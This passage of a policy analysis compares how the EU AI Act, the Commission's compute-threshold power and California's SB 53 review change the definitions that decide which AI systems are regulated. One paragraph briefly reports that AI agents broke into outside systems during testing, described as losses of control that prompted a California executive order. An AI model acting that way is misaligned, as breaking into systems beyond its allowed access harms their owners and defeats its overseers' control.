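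Suppose a lift manufacturer adds software that learns a building's daily traffic and sends empty lifts to the floors where people will probably be waiting. The manufacturer wants to shorten waiting times, but the software also prevents crowds from building up by the doors. A cautious lawyer could have called that a safety function under the old wording, which didn't mention the manufacturer's purpose. Under the new wording, software that stops the doors from closing on someone is still a safety component, but the traffic software is not, because its purpose is service efficiency and people only wait longer if it fails.

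The change makes sense for the lift, but as with the Act's other purpose tests, the result depends partly on how the provider describes its own product. The failure test limits this, since describing a product differently doesn't make its malfunctions less dangerous. But the provider will usually be the first to judge what a malfunction could do, and the answer isn't always obvious. For example, if the lift software sent people to a floor that was on fire, the manufacturer might blame the fire alarm system.

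The wording may also have opened a small gap. The definition covers danger to "persons or property", but the paragraph that brings dangerous systems back mentions only health and safety. An energy-saving feature in a boiler that could flood an empty house might therefore not be covered.

Lawmakers also narrowed the term before anyone had to comply with the duties that depend on it, which begin for products in August 2028. They had no record of harmless features being treated as high-risk, but waiting for one would have made companies pay for compliance that lawmakers already thought unnecessary.

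The Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of support for the new definition, because members had to accept or reject a whole package that also postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

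### The Commission's power over the 10^25 threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act, a binding measure that the Act empowers it to adopt. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. Lawmakers wanted the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

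In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the classification. Providers can already contest the classification when they notify the Commission, so a new procedure would probably help most with older models that are no longer among the most advanced.

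The Commission planned to brief EU governments on the threshold in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In February 2026, LexisNexis summarised a report on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. The July amendment did not change the threshold, and there was no public sign of a delegated act by early December.

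### Why a regulator might leave an outdated number alone

People who call the threshold outdated may want opposite changes, because the growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP is a reason to raise it and more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The Commission can leave the threshold as it is, but to choose a new number it would have to decide whether the stricter class is for the world's best models or for any model above a certain level of danger.

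Raising the threshold is also risky for the officials who do it. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10^26 would exclude about two thirds of the models expected to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. If one of those models then helped cause a disaster, people would blame the Commission. The main drawback of keeping the old number is extra work for companies, which is much less visible. France and Germany could fairly reply that this work falls partly on companies still trying to catch up with the leaders.

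Another reason to wait is that developers need to know the threshold in advance, because they plan large training runs months ahead and have to notify the Commission before they start. But the Commission could largely solve this problem by applying a new threshold only to later training runs.

The Commission's limited staff is a reason to raise the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model evaluation unit has 36 people, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models by the end of the year. The Commission could also keep the threshold and concentrate on a few companies. That would be convenient for the Commission, but a small provider would have to do all the paperwork without knowing whether the Commission would review it. No public information shows which of these considerations, if any, explains the delay.

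### California's yearly review

California's legislators first planned to let state officials adjust the definitions, but eventually kept that power for themselves. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a board that could change by regulation which models the bill covered. Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed that power in September 2025 to satisfy opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying.

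Under the final text, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of frontier developer each year and recommend any updates, but only the Legislature can make them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with AI training.

According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must consider in this review whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

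No available test does well on all of these criteria. Outsiders often can't check compute, and revenue doesn't measure any property of a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The existing numbers are therefore easier to adjust than to replace.

The department may also have reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. The law calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances. But the committee's analysis notes that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which suggests lowering it.

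The revenue test would be easier to improve. The law describes the intended targets as "well-resourced" frontier developers, so the department could reasonably recommend counting investment as well as revenue.

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026 but does not appear to have published a report by early December. As of August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, listed due dates up to 2039 and no filed report.

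The first report may matter more than the later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Other states have adopted similar laws, and New York copied California's definitions into its own statute, so a change in California would not automatically apply there.

### A faster review after the 2026 incidents

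After AI agents broke into outside systems during testing, Governor Newsom acted before the yearly review. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, he gave a different agency about two months to advise on strengthening SB 53. He asked it to consider widening the definition of "critical safety incident" to include the recent losses of control. A year earlier, lawmakers drafting SB 53 had narrowed parts of that definition to incidents that actually cause harm.

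The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would make the frontier definitions much less important, but the wording comes from a press release, not a bill.

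Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. In August, Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called for SB 53 to be amended to "expand safeguards". Legislators may therefore start rewriting the law in January, the same month they receive the department's first advice on its definitions.

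### Speed, control and lobbying

| Method | Who decides | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New law on safety components | European Parliament and Council | Definition narrowed |
| Delegated act on the 10^25 threshold | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | No change |
| Yearly advice in California | State Legislature | First report not yet published |

The new law was faster than a delegated act, which should be the fastest method because the Commission can adopt it without a new law. The Commission published its proposal for the wider package on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the amendment entered into force about eight months later. Lawmakers were in a hurry to postpone the high-risk duties before August 2026, and the new definition was in the same package. The Commission has no such deadline for the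 compute threshold. These are only three cases, but they suggest that a power to act quickly makes little difference without a pressing reason to use it.

New legislation gives elected politicians the most control, although it is hard for them to reject one bad definition in a large package. With a delegated act, they can only block what the Commission proposes. In California, elected legislators decide, but they can ignore the department's advice without voting on it or explaining why.

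None of these methods prevents lobbying. Companies' influence on California's SB 53 is visible in successive versions of the bill, which anyone can compare. Pressure on the Commission over a delegated act can be harder to see. California's yearly review may be more open, because the department reserves the right to publish every comment it receives, along with the sender's name. But a company that dislikes the department's advice can still lobby the legislators.

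A better system would combine the Commission's power with California's schedule. Each year, the regulator would have to either change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it, and elected politicians could block a change. A new threshold would apply only to training runs that start several months later, so developers could plan. The drawback is that companies would lobby every year, but the regulator could no longer leave an outdated threshold in place without defending it.

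### Changing coverage through guidelines

A regulator can also change what a definition covers in practice without using these procedures. The Commission raised its marker for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in an April 2025 consultation paper to 10^23 in its July guidelines. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had a formal power to block the change.

The Commission could move models across the 10^25 threshold without changing the number, by revising its guidelines on what counts as training compute. If it stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, some models just above the threshold would fall below it. If it started counting the compute used to train a distilled model's "parent", some small models would exceed it. The Commission has shown no sign of planning either change.

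Courts can reject the Commission's interpretation, but they are more likely to hear a challenge when the guidelines cover too much. A company has a good reason to challenge guidelines that it thinks wrongly include its product. If the guidelines wrongly leave the product out, the company has no reason to complain, and the people affected may never find out that the law should have protected them. Wrongful exclusions are therefore likely to last longer.
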